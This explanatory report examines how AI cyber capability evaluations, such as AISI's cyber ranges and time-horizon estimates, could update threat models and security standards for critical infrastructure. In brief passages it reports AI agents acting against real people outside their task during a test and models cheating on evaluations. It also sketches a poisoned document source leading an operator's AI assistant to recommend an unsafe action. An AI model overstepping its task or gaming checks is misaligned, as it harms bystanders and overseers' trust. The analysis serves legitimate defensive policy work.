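# Using AI Capability Evaluations to Update Security Standards and Threat Models for Critical Infrastructure

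## What capability evaluations measure and how security standards describe an attacker

A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, such as carrying out a multi-step cyberattack without human help. A security standard is a set of security requirements for operators of infrastructure such as power grids, waterworks and banks. Laws or regulators make some standards binding, and the rest are voluntary. AI developers and government institutes test new models around the time of release, often before it, but committees and regulators usually take years to revise a standard.

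Capability evaluations and security standards both concern what an attacker can do. Every standard is based on a threat model, which describes the skills, resources, aims and methods of the attackers a system must withstand. If an AI model lets a weak attacker do what only a strong one could do before, the threat model is out of date, and the requirements based on it may be too weak. Whether a test result can change a standard, by what route and how fast, differs a good deal between sectors.

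### Four kinds of test

The cheapest test to run is a question set. The model answers hundreds of written questions on subjects such as network protocols or growing viruses, and a program marks the answers against a key. This measures what the model knows, but knowing how a protocol works is very different from being able to break into a machine, so a high score alone is weak evidence of danger.

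In a capture-the-flag task, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve a short string of text, the flag, that the tester has hidden inside. Human hackers have long competed at the same kind of task. Other tests isolate one part of an attack. ExploitBench, which appears in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the model a known vulnerability and requires it to build a complete working attack on it.

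The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a suite of narrow cyber tasks, graded by roughly how long a human expert would need to complete them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its November 2025 estimate was 8 months. Two models it reported on afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends, but AISI could not tell whether a new, faster trend had begun.

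A cyber range is a simulated network in which the attacker has to link many steps together. AISI has experts build its ranges as chains of machines, services and weaknesses, starting from the point where an attacker first gets onto the network. The score is the number of steps completed. On a 32-step corporate network, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. These ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so the scores are a poor guide to how the model would perform against a well-run security team. Ranges also become less useful as models improve, because a test that every strong model passes can no longer distinguish between them. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that models were already becoming too capable for the benchmarks of hacking skill by July 2026.

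Question sets, flags and ranges test the model alone, while an uplift trial measures how much the model helps people. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without an AI model, and the uplift is the difference in success rate between the groups. Suppose 12 of 40 novices finish a task unaided and 20 of 40 finish it with a model. The uplift is 20 percentage points, but with groups that small the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 41 points, so the result is consistent with the model making no difference. Of these measurements, uplift bears most directly on a threat model because it describes a change in what a given kind of person can do. It is also slow and expensive to measure, and the model under test may be obsolete before the trial ends.

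Outside readers of a cyber evaluation also need to know whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators often test versions that will not refuse harmful requests, while the public gets the model with its refusals in place, so the score may not describe what attackers can do with that model today. But attackers can also use open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and whose safeguards users can remove. These trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal evaluations during 2025. The institute later measured narrower gaps, though it cautioned that open models might not repeat the latest jumps. A score with safeguards off therefore seems best read as early warning of what a much larger group of attackers may be able to do in perhaps half a year or less.

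### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Developers test their own models first. By 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, which are policies that state which dangerous capabilities they look for and what they will do if they find them. A well-built framework contains if-then rules that require protective measures to reach a matching level if a risk indicator reaches a threshold. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The researchers objected in particular to phrases like "may consider" at the points where a company would have to act, and to thresholds such as "severe" that nobody can measure.

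Even if they were better drafted, these if-then rules would be of little use to a grid operator, because the "then" half binds the developer. It can require the developer to delay a release or tighten a filter, but it doesn't require anyone to review the security rules for a substation.

The British government tests models through AISI, and the US government does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026 (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*). By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). The White House's own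 framework for testing models' hacking ability, reported in August 2026, is voluntary (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*).

Evaluation results can also stop coming for reasons unrelated to policy. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, and its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most evaluation work could resume.

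Developers publish a system card with a new model, which describes its tests and their outcomes. Institutes publish reports and blog posts. The remaining results stay inside government. NIST notes that CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, and that experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. A utility's security manager can read a system card but will not ordinarily see classified results.

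### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027, legally require part of this reporting. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

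The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this summary in a system card. They may redact anything that would expose trade secrets or endanger public safety, national security or their own cybersecurity. The New York State Senate's *§ 1421. Transparency requirements* (2026) allows the same redactions.

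Developers give other information to officials in confidence. Large developers send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months, and all frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents". In California, both go to the Office of Emergency Services, and developers have 15 days to report an incident. The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) gives them 72 hours and directs reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services.

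A startling test result is not an incident under either law. The New York State Senate's *§ 1420. Definitions* (2026), which matches California's list in substance, covers four kinds of incident: theft or alteration of model files that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. A model taking over a simulated power plant injures no one, so it does not start a reporting deadline.

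The definition of catastrophic risk has a gap that matters more for infrastructure. It includes "expert-level assistance" to a person for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model carries them out with no meaningful human oversight. A model that makes a mediocre hacking crew much more capable, while the crew stays in charge, appears to fall outside the definition, even though a utility would especially want to know about that kind of help. Developers may report it anyway, but these clauses do not require them to.

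Neither law requires anyone to send information to a utility or a standards committee. California's officials may pass incident reports to the federal government or to suitable state agencies. The New York State Senate text lets the new office forward the internal-use summaries as well, and *§ 1429. Rulemaking authority* (New York State Senate, 2026) lets it add reporting duties later. Banking may have a slight advantage here because the department that houses the office also supervises banks.

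### Where a standard keeps its attacker

A security standard turns general concerns into requirements that an auditor can check, such as who may log in remotely, how soon to install a patch, what to record and how to restore service. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq et al., 2026) describes how governments have moved from voluntary practice toward enforceable duties. For example, Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors and requires operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management program.

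A standard can describe the attacker in its own text. IEC 62443, the international series for industrial control systems, defines security levels from 1 to 4, each tied to a stronger attacker. Anyone can compare a test result with these descriptions to see whether they still fit, but the committee has to revise the text to change them.

Other standards leave the reader to infer the attacker from the controls. NERC CIP, the mandatory standards for the North American bulk power system, consists largely of things operators must do. A rule that gives operators a month to deal with a patch makes sense only if attackers usually need longer than that to exploit a published flaw, or if hurrying would do more damage than the attack. If AI shortens the attacker's time to a day, the rule protects less, but the change could easily go unnoticed because the rule doesn't state how fast it assumes attackers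 are.

Nuclear regulators describe the attacker a plant must be able to defeat in a separate document, the design basis threat. They can revise it without rewriting every requirement that depends on it, but its details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test result has changed it. Under Australia's act, operators write much of the attacker's description themselves, in their own risk programs. An operator could update its program the week a result comes out or wait until the next review.

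All of these draw on threat assessments, in which a government or sector body periodically judges which threats are likely and serious. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes several, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, with projections to 2028. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judged that AI was unlikely to change the goals of hostile actors fundamentally and highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In a threat model, this means that attackers' skills, resources and methods change while their aims stay roughly the same. Capability evaluations do not measure aims, which is one reason a test score alone cannot be converted into a likelihood of attack.

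Evidence from real attacks does not yet match the evidence from tests. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in late November that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited was new. These attackers work quickly and at low cost, using known methods. The newest range results suggest an attacker who can find an unplanned route through a better-defended network, so a standards committee that waits for incidents will plan for the less capable attacker.

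### Attackers' AI and operators' AI

Infrastructure operators also use AI, and securing their tools is a different problem from defending against attackers who use AI. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a transmission operator whose AI assistant helps to sort incidents and plan maintenance. An adversary corrupts one of the assistant's document sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, and a tired operator accepts it. Staff also bring in AI tools without permission. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations, and all but one organization reported unsanctioned use. *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes how government defenders in Britain are also experimenting with AI.

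Capability evaluations of the kind described above are hardly relevant to any of this. They measure what a model can do for an attacker, and a model that scores zero on every cyber range could still mislead a control room. The usual split between attacks using AI and attacks on AI is useful for revising standards, because the two are tested differently and call for different requirements. When a cyber range result prompts someone to reconsider how strong an attacker a standard should expect, only attackers' use of AI is at issue. Thapa and colleagues think the split misses too much because real incidents mix the two. That is a fair point about incidents, since an attacker might well use one model to write the false document that fools another.

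### From a result to a changed requirement

For a capability evaluation to alter what an operator actually does by way of a standard, six things have to happen:

1. A developer or an institute produces a result.
2. The result reaches the sector.
3. Someone interprets it for that sector's systems.
4. A threat assessment changes.
5. A requirement changes.
6. Operators comply.

The early steps can go quickly. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest range, with safeguards disabled. The NCSC, which AISI had consulted while building its harder ranges, responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By the next day, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) was reporting the NCSC's call for organizations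 to reassess their resilience. That call is general, so each sector still has to work out what the result means for its own equipment.

An invented water company that serves 90,000 people illustrates how an evaluation result might apply to a particular plant. Its staff adjust the chlorine dose from a control room, and a maintenance contractor can reach the same controllers over the internet with a password that six people share. In March, an institute reports that an AI model has taken over a simulated industrial network without human help, and in April the national cyber agency sends the water sector a short notice. The company's one security engineer has to decide what the notice means for this plant. The simulated network ran common software, while the company's controllers are twenty years old and poorly documented, which should slow a model down, although the shared password should speed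 it up.

In November, the government's yearly assessment for the sector lists criminal groups, not only states, as able to tamper with dosing. The regulator proposes requiring individual accounts and a second login check for all remote access, takes comments, and issues the rule early in the third year. Operators have about a year to comply, and the deadline falls three years after the test.

Those three years are the revision lag, the time from the first evidence of a changed threat to the date on which operators must comply with a changed requirement. The engineer could have replaced the shared password in April without waiting for a new requirement, and some companies would do so. A binding requirement exists for companies that would not, or that could not get the money until a regulator insisted.

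Meanwhile, the models keep improving. If the length of cyber tasks they can complete continued to double every 8 months, AISI's older estimate, it would grow about 23-fold over those three years. If it doubled every 4.7 months, it would grow about 200-fold. An extrapolation that long deserves little weight, but even at the slower rate, the company would be meeting a rule based on a much weaker model than those in use by then.

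## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on an industrial plant

Most evaluations of hacking ability set an AI model against ordinary office software. AISI also has a cyber range called Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system, so it is the evaluation most relevant to industrial security standards. In April 2026 AISI reported that the strongest model it had tested could not finish Cooling Tower. In May a newer version of the same model finished it, but in June that model's successor did not. Knowing what the range contains and why the results changed helps an engineer use them to judge the danger to a real plant.

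### The two ranges

Cooling Tower has seven steps and involves both ordinary IT and operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes such as turbines, pumps and breakers. AISI usually reports it alongside The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in 4 subnets (separate sections of the network). AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for The Last Ones. Although Cooling Tower has fewer steps, models have had far more trouble with it.

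The attacker in The Last Ones has to steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists the work involved: scouting the network, exploiting weak software, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine, and reverse engineering. A speaker in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* stressed that a model must be able to backtrack, and to take a weakness it found in one part of the network and use it in another. A single capture-the-flag task requires little backtracking or reuse of this kind.

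The model works through a simple agent program that lets it run commands from Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking tools, read the output and decide what to try next. AISI records how many steps each run completes and whether it reaches the end. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model averaged 22 steps over ten runs and reached the end in three of them, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. The two measures can give quite different impressions, because a model that stopped at step 22 every time would have the same average but would never reach the database.

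Each run has a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A 100-million-token run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100-million limit. Its score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what it could do in the same network with more tokens.

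Both ranges begin with the attacker already inside the network, so the model does not have to choose a victim or get past the outer defenses. This starting point is plausible for the water company in the earlier example, with its shared contractor password. But the results don't measure how often an attacker would get that far.

### Results from April to July 2026

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps. In April, Mythos Preview failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the IT sections. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, so the failure was not good evidence that controllers were safe.

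In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10.

Early checkpoints of the next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, did worse on the industrial range. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that in AISI's tests they matched the earlier 6 of 10 on The Last Ones but did not finish Cooling Tower, where they completed two OT milestones and none of the other five.

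| Model | Reported | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not finished |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos 5, early checkpoints | June 2026 | 6 of 10 | Not finished |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | Not reported |

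Ten runs are too few to rank models that are close together. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with anything from about 31% to 83%. If Mythos Preview's true rate on Cooling Tower were near 11%, an equally good model would fail all ten runs almost a third of the time, so Mythos 5's failure may be partly bad luck. The first success on Cooling Tower is firmer evidence than any of the rates, because a single complete run proves that a model can do it.

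By July the corporate range was becoming less useful for telling the best models apart. NIST reported that four publicly released closed models had solved it, the two most capable in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. It also reported that the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to release its weights, solved it once.

AISI had already started using a harder range, Doing Life. It resembles The Last Ones, but every machine runs antivirus software, older protocols are disabled, and machines must sign their traffic cryptographically to prevent tampering in transit. As of the Mythos 5 tests, no model had finished it. The best attempts reached step 21 of 23, so these basic defenses left only a narrow margin.

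### Cyber time horizons

AISI has too few ranges to show how fast models are improving, so it uses its larger suite of narrow cyber tasks and a measure called the time horizon. A task's length is the time an expert takes to complete it. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then fits a curve to a model's results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes. Given 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI would expect it to succeed on 80% of 16-minute tasks similar to those in the suite.

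To get a trend, AISI fits an exponential to the horizons of the best models at each date. If the horizon is H₀ at the start and doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d).

AISI's February 2026 estimate of the doubling time, d, was 4.7 months, down from 8 in November. Leaving out any single model moves the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a nonprofit that measures time horizons on software engineering tasks, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The two groups use different tasks, so their agreement lends the estimate some support.

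The suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth too once AISI removed the token cap. A time horizon can be estimated only if a model fails some tasks. These models rarely fail, and without the cap they succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Partly for this reason, AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens, though it acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

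The token cap also affects how fast progress appears to be. When AISI raised it to 50 million tokens, the time horizon of frontier models rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher figure is an extrapolation, because it exceeds the longest task in the suite. For models from the preceding year, the trend was about 60% steeper under the higher cap, enough to shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore applies to models under a tight cap, which a well-funded attacker would not face.

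### What a plant engineer can infer

AISI judges that the strongest models can attack small, weakly secured company networks on their own once they have access. As of June, it had drawn no strong conclusion about OT, at least for Mythos 5. The May result seems to justify a slightly stronger conclusion than AISI's, that threat models are now wrong to assume no AI agent could complete an industrial attack unaided. Nobody knows how often an agent would succeed against a particular plant.

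The absence of defenders is probably the most important limit. In the original ranges nobody responds to the intruder, and in AISI's tests of Mythos 5 the system recorded detections but nobody acted on them. With a 30% success rate per run, an attacker who can make ten independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success, and at Opus prices ten runs cost about $850. On a live network with someone watching, defenders may stop the attacker after the first failed attempt. A plant where nobody reads the alarms at night is closer to the simulation.

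In April, AISI responded to this limitation with a plan for ranges that have active monitoring and real-time incident response. Doing Life carried out part of this plan. As of late November, AISI had not announced any results from a range with active defenders in the titles or summaries of its blog posts.

Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, looked at stealth more directly in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%. Evasion hardly improved between the two models, which helps only operators who monitor their networks and act on what they see.

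Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own rating of the model. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first system that OpenAI says has reached its "Critical" level for cyber capability. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Both findings can be true if "hardened" and "fully hardened" mean different things, but then an engineer can't tell from the terms alone which one applies to a given plant.

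Another limit is that the range has only twenty machines and a planted route from start to finish, whereas a real network may have thousands of dead ends and possibly no route at all. AISI responds that it builds the ranges from weaknesses that are common in real deployments, such as outdated software and reused passwords. There is also a little evidence from a network where nobody planted anything. In July AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used frontier models to examine a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found several real problems, including an unknown misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. I would not rely heavily on this for OT, because people were directing the work and the target was a cloud system.

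The suite has few long tasks. AISI says a larger sample could move its horizon estimates up or down, and it is building tougher evaluations. The shortage matters less to engineers than to statisticians, because an attack that would take a skilled team several weeks to prepare is far outside what the suite can measure in any case.

A limitation that is harder to overcome is that Cooling Tower is the only OT scenario among these results. Another plant would have different controllers, software and ways for a process to fail safely. The published results also don't make clear what stops the models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a research group's review of the public evidence, notes that AISI gives no average score for the successful Mythos Preview checkpoint on this range, so outsiders know that seven of its ten runs fell short but not where they ended.

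If models mostly fail in the IT sections of the attack, general improvement at hacking, which has been fast, will let them attack plants without special knowledge of controllers. If they mostly fail at the controllers, old and poorly documented equipment may protect a plant for somewhat longer. The April stall suggests that the IT sections are the main obstacle, and the two OT milestones that Mythos 5 completed may too. This evidence is thin, but engineers deciding where to spend money this year should probably not count on obscure controllers to stop an attacker who has already compromised the office network.

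The limited token budget probably makes the scores too low, but cheating can make them too high. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Some shortcuts exploit flaws in the test software and are useless to a real attacker, but others exploit weaknesses that the designers overlooked, which a real attacker might also use. Telling these apart requires reading the record of each run, which outsiders usually cannot do.

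### Two versions of one model, and a yearly review

A sector body that closed its annual threat assessment at the end of April 2026 could accurately have written, on the public evidence, that no AI model had completed AISI's simulated industrial attack. That statement would have become false within weeks but stayed in print until the following spring. A body that closed its assessment in June and looked only at the newest Mythos model would also have recorded a failure on Cooling Tower, even though a model had completed it a month earlier.

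The model was still called Claude Mythos Preview and there was no product launch, so a reviewer who updated the assessment only when a developer announced a new model would have missed the change. According to Epoch AI, partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted program for securing critical software, had been able to use the much stronger version since April 7, so AISI's first published results, in its April report, described a weaker version than the one already in use outside the company.

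The difference between the versions on The Last Ones could be noise, since 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 are statistically hard to tell apart. But Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found the April version roughly 7 months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The early version was close to GPT-5.5, which was about 3 months ahead. If the central estimates are right, the two versions, which share a name, were about four months of ordinary progress apart.

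Even ordinary progress is fast for a yearly review cycle. The time horizon grows 2.8-fold between annual reviews if it doubles every 8 months, and almost 6-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A reviewer who records only a model's name and score will have trouble working out later what changed, because the checkpoint and the token budget can each affect the result as much as a new model does. A later release date doesn't always mean greater capability, either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, places that model's cyber capabilities below those of Mythos 5, released in June.

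There may also be no new result to record, because AISI depends on developers for access to models before release. In September Anthropic declined to give it Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before launch, as Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. A reviewer who found no AISI score for that model at launch could not have concluded from this that the threat had stopped growing.

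## Risk models that turn a test score into a likelihood of attack

A score on Cooling Tower measures how often a model completes one simulated attack when someone directs it to. A standards committee needs to know how many attackers will try, how often they will succeed against real plants, and how much damage they will do. NERC, for example, has criteria for judging how likely a threat is, and a score from a simulated attack doesn't meet them by itself. Quantitative risk models try to derive these figures from test scores by splitting an attack into steps and estimating how much AI helps with each.

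The usual output is expected harm, the average loss per year:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × loss per success

If an attack has several steps that must all succeed, its probability of success is the product of each step's probability of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose criminals make 40 attempts a year to tamper with chlorine dosing at companies like the invented water company, and each success costs $10 million. All the numbers are invented. An attacker must log in remotely, cross from the office network to the control network, take over the dosing controllers, and finish before staff step in.

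| Case | Log in | Cross networks | Take over controllers | Finish in time | Overall success | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 50% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.5% | $2 million |
| AI helps with the login | 90% | 40% | 5% | 50% | 0.9% | $3.6 million |
| AI helps with the controllers | 50% | 40% | 25% | 50% | 2.5% | $10 million |
| AI makes every step but the controllers certain | 100% | 100% | 5% | 100% | 5% | $20 million |

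Without AI, one attempt in 200 succeeds, or about one success every five years. Raising the chance of success at the login step by 40 percentage points adds $1.6 million to the yearly loss, while raising it at the controller step by 20 points adds $8 million.

This is because raising a step's probability from p to q multiplies the total by q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, no step can raise the total by more than a factor of 1/p, which is 2 for the login and 20 for the controllers. In the last row, AI has raised the probability of every other step to 1, and 19 attempts in 20 still fail at the controllers. If AI later got attackers past the controllers half the time, crossing between the networks would become the hardest remaining step, with a 40% chance of success.

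A bad estimate of the hardest step distorts the expected loss the most. If the chance of success at the controller step could be anywhere from 1% to 15%, the expected loss without AI could be anywhere from $0.4 million to $6 million.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, is the main attempt to turn test scores into likelihoods of attack for AI-assisted hacking. It presents nine models, each for a particular kind of attacker, target and method. The scenarios range from amateur phishing to state espionage against a weapons maker. Attackers are graded on a scale from the research organization RAND, which runs from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top operations of the most capable states.

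Two of the nine concern electric utilities. In both, a state-level team (OC4) gets in through an unknown flaw in a VPN, the software that staff use to log in remotely. The team then crosses into the control systems and opens circuit breakers. The smaller utility is regional, with about 500,000 customers, tens of thousands of whom lose power. The larger has 7 to 9 million customers, roughly a million of whom lose power when the team attacks about 30 substations.

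Every model has the same four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. The researchers based the steps of an attack on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts hacking methods under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access or moving between machines. They dropped any tactic whose failure would not ruin the attack.

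The paper gives full inputs for one scenario, in which ransomware gangs of about ten people attack firms with 75 to 250 employees. The baseline assumes that AI gives the gangs no meaningful help. Nine steps have probabilities below 100%, from 50% for running malicious code to 90% for collecting the victim's data, and together they multiply to 6.4%. Murray and colleagues then calculated

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

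### From benchmark scores to uplift

To add AI to the risk model, the researchers needed to link test scores to each factor. They used two benchmarks, Cybench, which consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench, which is built from real vulnerabilities that companies had paid rewards for. They ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty, then asked experts how likely attackers would be to complete a given step if they had an AI model that could solve a particular task and all the easier ones.

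The ranking produces some odd results. The best agent on BountyBench had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. The researchers added up these ranks and credited the agent with solving the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of those. They acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect. Some benchmarks are also only weakly related to the estimates they inform. For example, Cybench informs the estimate for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well a gang could encrypt the victim's files.

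Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert made about 50 estimates. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. This is a form of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their judgments after seeing those of others.

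The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those distributions. Each run uses one expert's answers for every factor, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates are not mixed with other experts' estimates. The simulation produces a range of expected harm that reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement among experts.

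The nine experts covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, including both utilities, the estimates came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five invented security specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. These simulated experts also estimated the ransomware scenario. Their probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by up to 70%. The increase in total risk based on the humans' estimates was in some cases more than ten times as large as the increase based on the simulated experts' estimates.

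The simulated experts' most likely values for ransomware were as follows.

| Factor | Without AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Gaining initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |

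The most likely annual harm rises from $103 million with the AI of late 2025 to $196 million with the stronger AI. The baseline of $102 million isn't comparable with these simulated figures because it just multiplies best guesses together. The 90% interval for the stronger AI runs from $30 million to $2.9 billion, a factor of nearly 100. The near-doubling is probably more reliable than either dollar figure, because an error in the baseline number of gangs, for example, would affect both.

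The AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower the risk in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, but they had also given narrower ranges than the baseline did, which pulled down the averages. Part of the apparent drop is therefore a flaw in the estimates rather than an effect of AI.

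For the larger utility, the simulated experts judged that the AI of late 2025 could not give meaningful help with the sophisticated exploits required, but that AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. This is a useful hypothesis for a grid regulator but not yet evidence, because it comes from a language model's reasoning about benchmarks that contain no power equipment.

### Which stages AI makes cheaper

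In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is AI sharply lowering the cost of attack stages that used to need rare skill or months of work, such as finding an unknown vulnerability. Many more groups could then afford attacks that once required ample funding, which would increase both attempts and successes in the expected harm formula.

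The researchers drew up seven typical attack chains from more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks. They used incident records and expert interviews to find the bottlenecks, the stages that cost attackers most. Then they chose 50 tests of the skills those bottlenecks require, to score each model on how much it cuts the cost of an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a related measure from the AI company Magic, which set its danger threshold at a tenfold cut in attackers' costs.

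Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model now long out of date, solved 11 of the 50 tests. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection and attribution (40%) and lowest at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). Rodriguez and colleagues took this to mean that, for defenders, the later stages of an attack, where an intruder hides and holds on to access, deserved more attention than evaluators were giving them.

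The 2025 ranking of the stages may not hold for long, however. In Irregular's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra was much weaker at evasion than at network attacks. The two sets of tests differ, so the comparison is loose, but a sector body that set its priorities by the 2025 ranking would have good reason to check them again.

This method identifies the stages where AI helps, but it also gives no likelihood of attack, so someone still has to estimate how many more attacks will follow. Murray and colleagues started with the DeepMind attack types but found that some, such as phishing, were only one step of an attack. They added complete attack sequences, including the sabotage of control systems.

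### Later models and operational technology

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply the same multiplication to common thresholds for AI developers. They also multiply the harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through a developer's service, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. They make clear that all of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses.

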